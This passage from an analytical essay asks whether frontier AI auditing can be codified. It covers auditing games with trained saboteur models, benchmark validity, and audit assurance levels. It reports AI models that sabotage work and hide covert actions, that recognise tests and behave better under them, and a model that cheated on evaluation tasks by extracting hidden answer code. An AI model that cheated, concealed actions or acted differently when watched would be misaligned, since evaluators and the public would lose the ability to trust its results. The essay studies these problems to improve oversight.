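It is less clear that the game measured skill, because the only team that failed was also the only one without the weights. If access made no difference, a single failure would still have fallen on that team a quarter of the time. Results from four teams therefore can't settle how much access mattered, but it plausibly mattered a lot. An exam that gives candidates the weights would not show that they could audit a model from outside, and outside auditors often have less access than the successful teams did.

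Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran another game at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless models. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours and the output of an automated auditing agent. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the others.

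Guessing by coin toss would get all five models right about once in 32 tries, so Bowman was probably not just lucky. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and one person's success is weak evidence of how other auditors would do.

Five models would also be too few for an examination, because an auditor who judges each model correctly 80% of the time would get all five right only about a third of the time. With 20 models and a pass mark of 15, she would pass about 80% of the time, and someone guessing at random would pass about 2% of the time. At Bowman's pace, the examination would take one working day. The expense would come from training the 20 models and replacing them once candidates had shared the answers.

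Examiners might also want to mark how a candidate reached her conclusion, since a lucky guess and a careful investigation can end in the same answer. The evidence on whether they could do this reliably is mixed. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) cites studies in which different markers gave the same school work different marks, and the same marker was inconsistent, even with detailed criteria. A 2013 study of surgeons is more encouraging. John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 weight-loss surgeons each to submit a video of an operation, and at least ten peers rated each video without knowing whose it was. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. The peers were judging something real, even if they could not have written it all down. Averaging ten ratings presumably helped, but using that many raters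 would make an examination for auditors even more expensive.

### Turning the skill into software

If a program can do part of an evaluator's work, that part need not depend on anyone's intuition. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool of the same name, in which an AI agent tests another model through invented conversations. In tests of 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions, the tool drew out deception, cooperation with human misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. According to the companion announcement, also titled *Petri*, a researcher can test an idea about a model with minutes of hands-on work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

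Bowman's game showed what such a tool can miss. He used a Petri run that had produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. The tool's report and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool almost always scored individual transcripts correctly, but combining the scores hid the evidence. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, which looks like no sabotage.

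Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading transcripts with high scores, especially for bizarre behaviour. The tool's scores weren't enough to identify them without him, but he needed the scores because reading every transcript in two hours would have allowed less than four seconds for each. Part of his method is now easy to write down, since he read the highest-scoring transcripts and didn't trust the average. A later version of Petri could probably do that by itself. It is harder to write down how to judge whether an odd transcript is evidence of sabotage or just of a badly behaved model. This was a problem in this game because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues note that the tool would have picked out all three saboteurs unaided if they had been compared with a normal production model.

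Practitioners had been less impressed by earlier tools. Eleven of 15 red-teamers told Ren and colleagues that they had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One said that human experts would have to supply the first examples and principles in each new field before a tool could work there. Microsoft's team uses its own automated tool heavily, mainly to test more broadly.

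Automating a skill is also different from codifying it. Petri's agent is a language model, and nobody can state the rules it follows, just as a cyclist can't state the rules she follows to stay upright. A standard could require auditors to run a particular version of Petri with particular settings, and a board could check that they had, but the auditors might not be able to justify the rule.

### What tacit skill prevents

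Tacit skill does little to prevent people from writing guidance. A guide to red-teaming, like a book about surgery, will be incomplete, but it can list known techniques, warn about crashed harnesses and advise readers to work beside someone experienced.

Tacitness is a much bigger obstacle to a written examination. An examiner can ask candidates to recognise the 35 techniques on Inie and colleagues' list, but not to choose the right one for a model that nobody has tested. A high mark might even mislead employers into thinking the candidate could make that choice. Performance examinations are possible, though they are expensive and would cover only the hidden behaviours that examiners know how to plant. DSIT distinguishes certification, through which a person develops expertise in a subject, from registration, which assesses the skills and experience a person already has. Registration suits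 a tacit skill better, provided the registrar can tell skill from mere years of service.

Enforcement would tend to favour whatever people can write down. One expert told Ren and colleagues that he tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. A board could easily check whether he had covered the list, and a tester who spent her time on a danger not on the list would look less diligent than one who finished the list.

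A board can sometimes discipline an auditor without relying on a written method. Like a court, it could ask experienced evaluators whether two days of elicitation was careless for the model she audited, and they might know the answer without being able to give a general rule. If they gave opposite answers, the board would have no fair basis for punishing her.

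## Do AI evaluations measure what they claim to measure?

Suppose a disciplinary board calls ten experienced evaluators, and all ten say that two days of elicitation on the auditor's simulated networks was careful work. Their agreement would clear her, but it would not show that a model that fails on those networks would also fail on real ones. Psychologists call this the problem of validity. They have worked on it for about a century because they test for things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their terms.

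### Construct, content and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions meant to detect social bias, shows how a test can fall short of this. One question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models by their accuracy on BBQ and found that the ranking was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A better BBQ score may therefore mean only that a model reasons better, yet developers often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new commercial model.

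A test has content validity if its questions represent all the important parts of what it is supposed to measure. Researchers often give models problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a good score would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. The auditor's simulated networks would have the same weakness if none of them contained the old medical equipment that hospitals keep connected.

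A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast something that matters outside the test, as an entrance exam does when high scorers go on to get better degrees. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Many people wanted to know whether such a model could also help a beginner in a laboratory, which is a question about predictive validity.

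A test can predict well even if nobody is sure what it measures. American insurers use credit records to help predict car insurance claims, and the reasons for the connection are still disputed. An auditor with a test like that could give a useful opinion without a theory of machine intelligence. But most AI tests have no record of successful predictions.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, the experts recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how its authors scored the answers, and what they concluded.

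Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper:

- About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is an example.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- About 12% took their tasks only from datasets that happened to be easy to get.
- Only 16% of the papers gave an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test when comparing models.
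- Just over half, 53%, offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

If we combine the first two figures on definitions, only about 41% of the papers gave a definition that experts would generally accept. An auditor looking for a ready-made criterion in this literature would usually not find an undisputed one.

The review leaves out benchmarks that developers built but never submitted to a conference, including many of the tests that matter for frontier models. Its percentages are also rough, because the reviewers did not always find the same faults. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement about AI evaluation therefore includes some disagreement about whether a given evaluation is good.

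The eight recommendations are more solid than the percentages, because an outsider can check whether someone has followed them without first deciding whether the benchmark works. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to define what they are measuring, avoid measuring anything else by accident, and choose tasks that represent the whole subject. Benchmark makers should also disclose the limits of any data they reuse, plan for questions leaking into training data, and use statistics to compare models. They should analyse the errors models make and explain why the benchmark is valid.

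If two tests both measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and a test of reasoning should rank them in a less similar order. Desai and colleagues checked this by running 56 benchmarks and comparing 48 of them, after excluding eight because of scoring problems or because the models scored too much alike. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models so similarly that the two labels hardly seemed to mean different things. Among safety tests, those that all claimed to measure refusal, or all claimed to measure bias, often produced unrelated rankings and sometimes nearly reversed ones.

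Two benchmarks' scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another language model, was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. If a standard only required a model to pass "a recognised bias test", the developer could probably get the result it wanted by picking the right test.

Those weak correlations do not prove that the safety tests are bad. As Desai and colleagues say, "bias" may refer to several different things, in which case two good tests could disagree. But an auditor who used the word "bias" alone in an opinion couldn't expect readers to understand the same thing by it.

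### Errors in the answer key

A test with a clear purpose can still be marked incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if the new code succeeds on automatic checks that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate problem, and developers began routinely quoting their scores on it when they launched a model.

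OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The company had asked at least six engineers to review each of the 138 problems that o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In about 35%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 19%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

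The 59.4% applies only to problems OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. If nobody could honestly solve those 82 and the other 418 were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. In that case, most of the gap between the best score at the time, 80.9%, and 100% could not be closed honestly.

Some models still solved flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning used information from release notes it had evidently seen in training. When another model questioned them skillfully, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite parts of some problems or their official solutions. The benchmark was therefore measuring memory as well as programming, with memorization raising scores and the flawed problems lowering them.

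OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task, found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

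The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would have scored about 70%, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. Some checks accepted incomplete solutions. Another company, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after it found models copying answers from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

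This history supports the immaturity objection fairly directly. Competent engineers had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and a standard written in 2025 could well have required auditors to use it. Programming should also be one of the easier skills to test, because code either does what someone asked or doesn't, whereas it is harder to decide whether a model has deceived someone.

Yet the audits followed steps that anyone could write down. OpenAI's reviewers took the problems that models failed, compared each problem's description with its checks, had several people judge each problem separately, and tried to get models to recite the answers. A standard requiring auditors to inspect a benchmark this way before relying on it would have stayed useful longer than either benchmark did.

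### From the screen to the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that checked a prediction from AI benchmarks. The trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked without instructions on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks.

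Four of the 77 beginners with AI models completed the work (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On its face, this is a failed prediction, because models that beat experts on written questions gave beginners no measurable advantage.

But nine successes are too few to support a strong conclusion. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without the models and 27% with them, an odds ratio of about 2.7. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the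 forecasters expected.

Unlike the main result, the secondary results tended to favor the AI group. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a gap just short of the usual threshold for significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

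*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a computer-based study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found a far larger effect. Beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The two studies differed in their tasks and participants, so the contrast doesn't measure how much of the benefit is lost between computer tasks and laboratory work, but it does make inferring results in one setting from results in the other risky.

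Part of the gap may come from what Collins calls somatic knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a pipette. Part of the gap may also come from poor elicitation, since 40% of participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. An auditor would want to know how much each contributes, because a gap due to poor elicitation gives less lasting reassurance, as beginners will learn to use the models better.

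The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials or join the steps into one process, and it tested beginners rather than trained biologists, using models from mid-2025. The METR post, written by someone who worked on the trial, warns that such studies may underestimate what people can do with a model outside the laboratory. It reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post recommends running trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks.

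Even a large, current trial would only predict what happens in laboratories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the study found that models made beginners five times as successful, forecasters would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They may be right that the effect would shrink outside the laboratory, but nobody has the outbreak data to check the figure.

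### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a threat to validity that examiners of humans seldom face. Everyone who takes a driving test knows that it is a test. If an AI model knows it is being tested and behaves better as a result, an auditor could observe it for weeks and learn only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 80% of tests. An auditor would see misbehaviour in about 1% of her test conversations. Running ten times as many tests would make her estimate more precise, but it would still be around 1% rather than 5%.

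Researchers have mostly measured whether models recognize tests by asking them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and programming sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that the model will rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. An earlier study of nine models reported scores of up to 0.83, and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

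A model that can tell it is being tested when asked may not consider the question otherwise, so other researchers have searched models' written reasoning for signs that they suspect a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and that Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because it talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable, a decision close to what accountants call a disclaimer of opinion.

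A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. Heidari and colleagues examined six openly available models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that partly separated test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers didn't mention a test, and the pattern barely predicted which ones did. The models were fairly small, and the pattern might not be awareness, since the test prompts may have differed from real conversations in topic as well as purpose. Still, an auditor who only counted a model's remarks about being tested would have little idea how often it had noticed.

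Findings conflict on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment on training models not to act covertly, for example by hiding what they had done from their users. The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this belief made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models believing they were being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a newer study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

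Both results could be true of different models or different kinds of test. Researchers have established that frontier models can often tell tests from real use, but not how often a model notices unprompted, or how much an auditor should discount a good result when it does. Measurements of this ability are also unreliable. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, and that the choice of questions could change a score by up to 0.08. These biases can be larger than the differences between the models.

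### What ten runs can show

Some of what an auditor needs to know about a test result is not in dispute at all. The UK's AI Security Institute runs models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. Two of its published results are 3 complete attacks in 10 runs and 6 in 10. Statisticians have several ways to say how far such small counts can mislead, and a common one, the Wilson interval, is:

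*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work when a model fails every run, because it gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
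|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

Two models that both succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in ten runs about 26% of the time, so 6 successes for one model and 3 for another don't show that the first is twice as capable. A score of zero should worry an auditor more, because a model that failed all ten runs might still succeed more than a quarter of the time.

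An examiner could already set questions on all of this and justify the marking, including questions on the formula's assumptions, mainly that the runs are independent and the harness stays the same. She could not justify a mark on whether 6 successes in 10 runs mean that the model would break into the hospital's network, where staff may notice odd behaviour and lock accounts.

### How psychologists codified validity

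Psychologists had the same difficulty and wrote standards anyway. The American Psychological Association published recommendations for tests in 1954, and they grew into the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which it now issues with two educational bodies. The current edition dates from 2014. It treats validity as a matter of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. A test is never simply valid, so the people who rely on it must argue for each use, and the *Standards* describe five kinds of evidence they can offer. For the auditor's simulated networks, the five might look like this:

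- **Content.** Security staff from several hospitals confirm that the networks include the main obstacles an attacker would meet.
- **Response processes.** The logs show that the model failed because it could not find a way in, rather than because the harness crashed or it suspected a test.
- **Internal structure.** Models that break into the hard networks generally break into the easy ones as well.
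- **Relations to other variables.** The scores agree with other tests of hacking, and predict how models do when a company invites them to attack its real network.
- **Consequences.** Developers have not begun training models to pass this test, now that a sale depends on it.

Psychologists agreed on this list without agreeing on what intelligence is or what validity means. In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that the profession misunderstood validity, and that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. In 2014 the *Standards* still defined validity in terms of evidence and use.

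American courts have enforced arguments of this kind. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court considered a paper mill's use of general ability tests that screened out Black applicants at a higher rate. The company had commissioned a study to show that the scores related to the jobs. The Court found the study defective because it compared the scores with supervisors' vague rankings, and because it covered experienced white workers although the mill gave the tests to new applicants, many of them neither experienced nor white. The justices relied on federal guidelines that drew on the psychologists' standards. They could see without a theory of ability that the company had checked its test on one group and used it on another, which is much the same mistake as testing a model with one harness and drawing conclusions about how it performs with another.

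This is the best answer, at least on validity, to the claim that AI evaluation is too immature to codify. A standard could require an auditor to state how she interprets a score, give her evidence under each of the five headings, and say where she has none. A board could discipline her for omitting any of this, even if evaluators still disagreed about which test was best.

The analogy has weak points, and the weakest is the fourth heading, predictive validity. Psychologists can follow thousands of applicants and see how they do in the job. Desai and colleagues had 53 models, many of them close relatives, and nobody has a list of real attacks to compare with the scores. People are also alike in ways that help testers. A student who can do long division can almost certainly add, but a model may solve a hard problem and fail an easier one. Psychologists had also been testing intelligence for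 about half a century before they wrote the first recommendations in 1954, long enough to have learned what could go wrong, sometimes by harming the people they tested. A validity standard for AI would therefore often lead an honest auditor to report that she has no evidence of predictive validity, which readers could not learn from a benchmark score alone.

Guidance of this kind already exists. Bean and colleagues published their recommendations as a checklist, and suggest that authors attach the completed checklist to their papers and give a reason for each item they skip. Li and colleagues want evaluators to report, alongside each safety result, how easily models can tell that they are being tested. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* for public comment. It covers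 choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, followed in February. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and those questions are a random sample of a larger subject, its accuracy on the whole subject could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. If the benchmark's makers picked the questions for convenience, as many do, that range understates the uncertainty. Both NIST documents are voluntary, so auditors have to follow them only if a contract or regulator requires it.

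## Would competent auditors of a frontier model agree?

Two auditors could follow NIST's draft practices and still give opposite opinions on the same model. They might choose different benchmarks, run them with different harnesses or interpret the same scores differently. They might even examine different things, because people who write about audits of frontier models disagree about what an audit should cover.

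### Auditing the whole company

The most ambitious proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). Its 48 authors work at evaluation organisations, universities, think tanks and companies, but any of them except Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, may disagree with parts of it, so it may not represent a consensus.

They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as pursuing the wrong goal; poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or users' data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, relevant regulations and industry best practice. The cyberattack claim in the earlier example covers only a small part of deliberate misuse.

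Brundage and colleagues mainly argue that an auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the company. They call such mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor treats one part of the company as if it represented the whole. Suppose she tests the model that a hospital will buy, and it fails all 300 attempts. The developer might also be running a riskier model internally that nobody showed her. It might give the hospital's version a new tool a week after she leaves. The model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when another program splits the job into small steps. Or the developer might defend its product well but leave the weights on a badly guarded research server.

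To avoid such errors, she would examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Unexplained use of computing power, for example, could reveal an undisclosed training run.

### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can examine all of this in a few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

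| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with its safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas she did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
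| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word for things she cannot test. She might report that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues admit that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for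 AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology that is not ready. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor would have to account for the company's computing power in detail, which is technically difficult. She would also need to inspect valuable systems without being able to leak them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a tool for this, but only on small, non-production systems. AAL-4 also requires chips that can prove what they have run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

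The levels should make audits easier to compare, but two people might classify the same audit differently. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI sounds like AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to rely mainly on direct evidence, and OpenAI's control over interviews and information may leave Apollo relying on the company's account.

A higher AAL mainly reduces the risk that the company has misled the auditor or shown her too little. It does less to establish that her tests measure the right thing, so two AAL-4 auditors with complete access could still disagree about whether the simulated networks resemble the hospital's.

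### Narrower accounts

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes a more modest role for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's work, for example by rerunning the 300 attempts or checking the developer's reasoning, test the same claim by their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The report explicitly excludes "broader AI auditing practices", and it describes developers as engaging assessors when and as deeply as seems useful. A developer could follow it by asking an outsider to repeat one test, which Brundage and colleagues would not consider an audit.

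AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio used, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It covers the conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises these as enough access, computing power and time, and the freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. At a minimum, evaluators should be able to ask the model any question they like.

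SecureBio has published how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters, refuses funding that depends on the results, and lets developers ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings. If it removes anything, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) focuses on the contract between evaluator and developer. It recommends terms on access, security, independence and legal protection, and suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not become too familiar with the developer.

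All four accounts support independent judgment, clear terms or methods, and protection of the developer's secrets. They differ over whether the outsider should study a company, a model or one claim, and over who decides how much time the outsider gets. The accounts that discuss testing generally let assessors choose their own tests, although the Forum's members may ask assessors only to check existing tests. When NIST planned a general standard on testing AI, it likewise did not expect to prescribe particular methods, because they were changing too much.

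Some of this agreement is between documents that share authors. The reference to AEF-1 in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists seven AEF-1 authors, at least four of whom also worked on the paper by Brundage and colleagues. Agreement between these two documents is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement between independent ones would be.

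An auditor could satisfy nearly all these recommendations and still have to decide for herself how to score a doubtful result.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that changed more than twentyfold depending on a single scoring decision. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

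METR normally counts cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

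How an evaluator counts cheating can change the result of an audit. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 40 of 100 attempts, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. An auditor who passes models that succeed less than half the time would pass this one only if cheating counts as failure.

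A standard could make auditors agree by prescribing one of these rules, but the right rule depends on the purpose of the audit. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. For an auditor checking whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, cheating may be evidence of that ability. If the model failed to break into the simulated network but gained access to the file where the harness recorded its score, she should not simply record a failure.

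METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Evaluators who disagreed about the time horizon might have agreed on the final opinion if they trusted OpenAI's scores. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information.

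### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported both that score and a score of 62.7% from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't favour any developer, and the 99.9% came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

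Both scores can be correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, and a buyer choosing between Astra and a competitor would probably want it. An auditor checking a claim that a model cannot do something would need the higher score, because an attacker can also build a better harness.

This kind of disagreement is easier to prevent than the one about cheating. Two auditors who knew whether their readers wanted a comparison or an upper limit would probably choose the same harness. A rule requiring them to name the harness and the purpose would let readers see why their scores differed.

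### Different amounts of time

SecureBio had four days with Astra, compared with the 20 in AEF-1, and such short access was not unusual. SecureBio had access to early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, at most six working days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

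Short evaluations can make equally good teams disagree. Suppose only one method of attack would make a model succeed at a task, a competent team needs ten days on average to find it, and the chance of finding it is the same every day. A team with four days would find it about 33% of the time, and a team with 20 days about 86% of the time. Two teams with four days each would reach different results 44% of the time. If both had 20 days, that would fall to 23%, even with the same skills and methods.

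Even that 23% would come from chance alone, so a disciplinary board could not treat disagreement between two auditors as proof that one was careless. Requiring a minimum number of days would still reduce disagreement, as long as the requirement applied to both the developer and the auditor.

Outside auditors sometimes cannot properly test the final version of a system. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious way around its cyber protections. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version. Only OpenAI had evidence about the final safeguards, so the two did not disagree about them.

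### Conclusions that do not quite meet

OpenAI and the security company Irregular both assessed Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the company's Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

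These findings might conflict, or "fully hardened" might be a stricter standard than "well-protected". The companies used different tests, so nobody can tell from the wording. Both companies considered the model dangerous, and a government deciding whether to restrict it might not need to know more. The hospital in the earlier example would need to know which phrase describes its own network. If OpenAI and Irregular had agreed beforehand on what counted as a protected system, readers could see whether they disagreed.

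### Testing together

National AI institutes have worked on the same tests more than most other evaluators have. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Singapore and Kenya, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and published three joint testing exercises.

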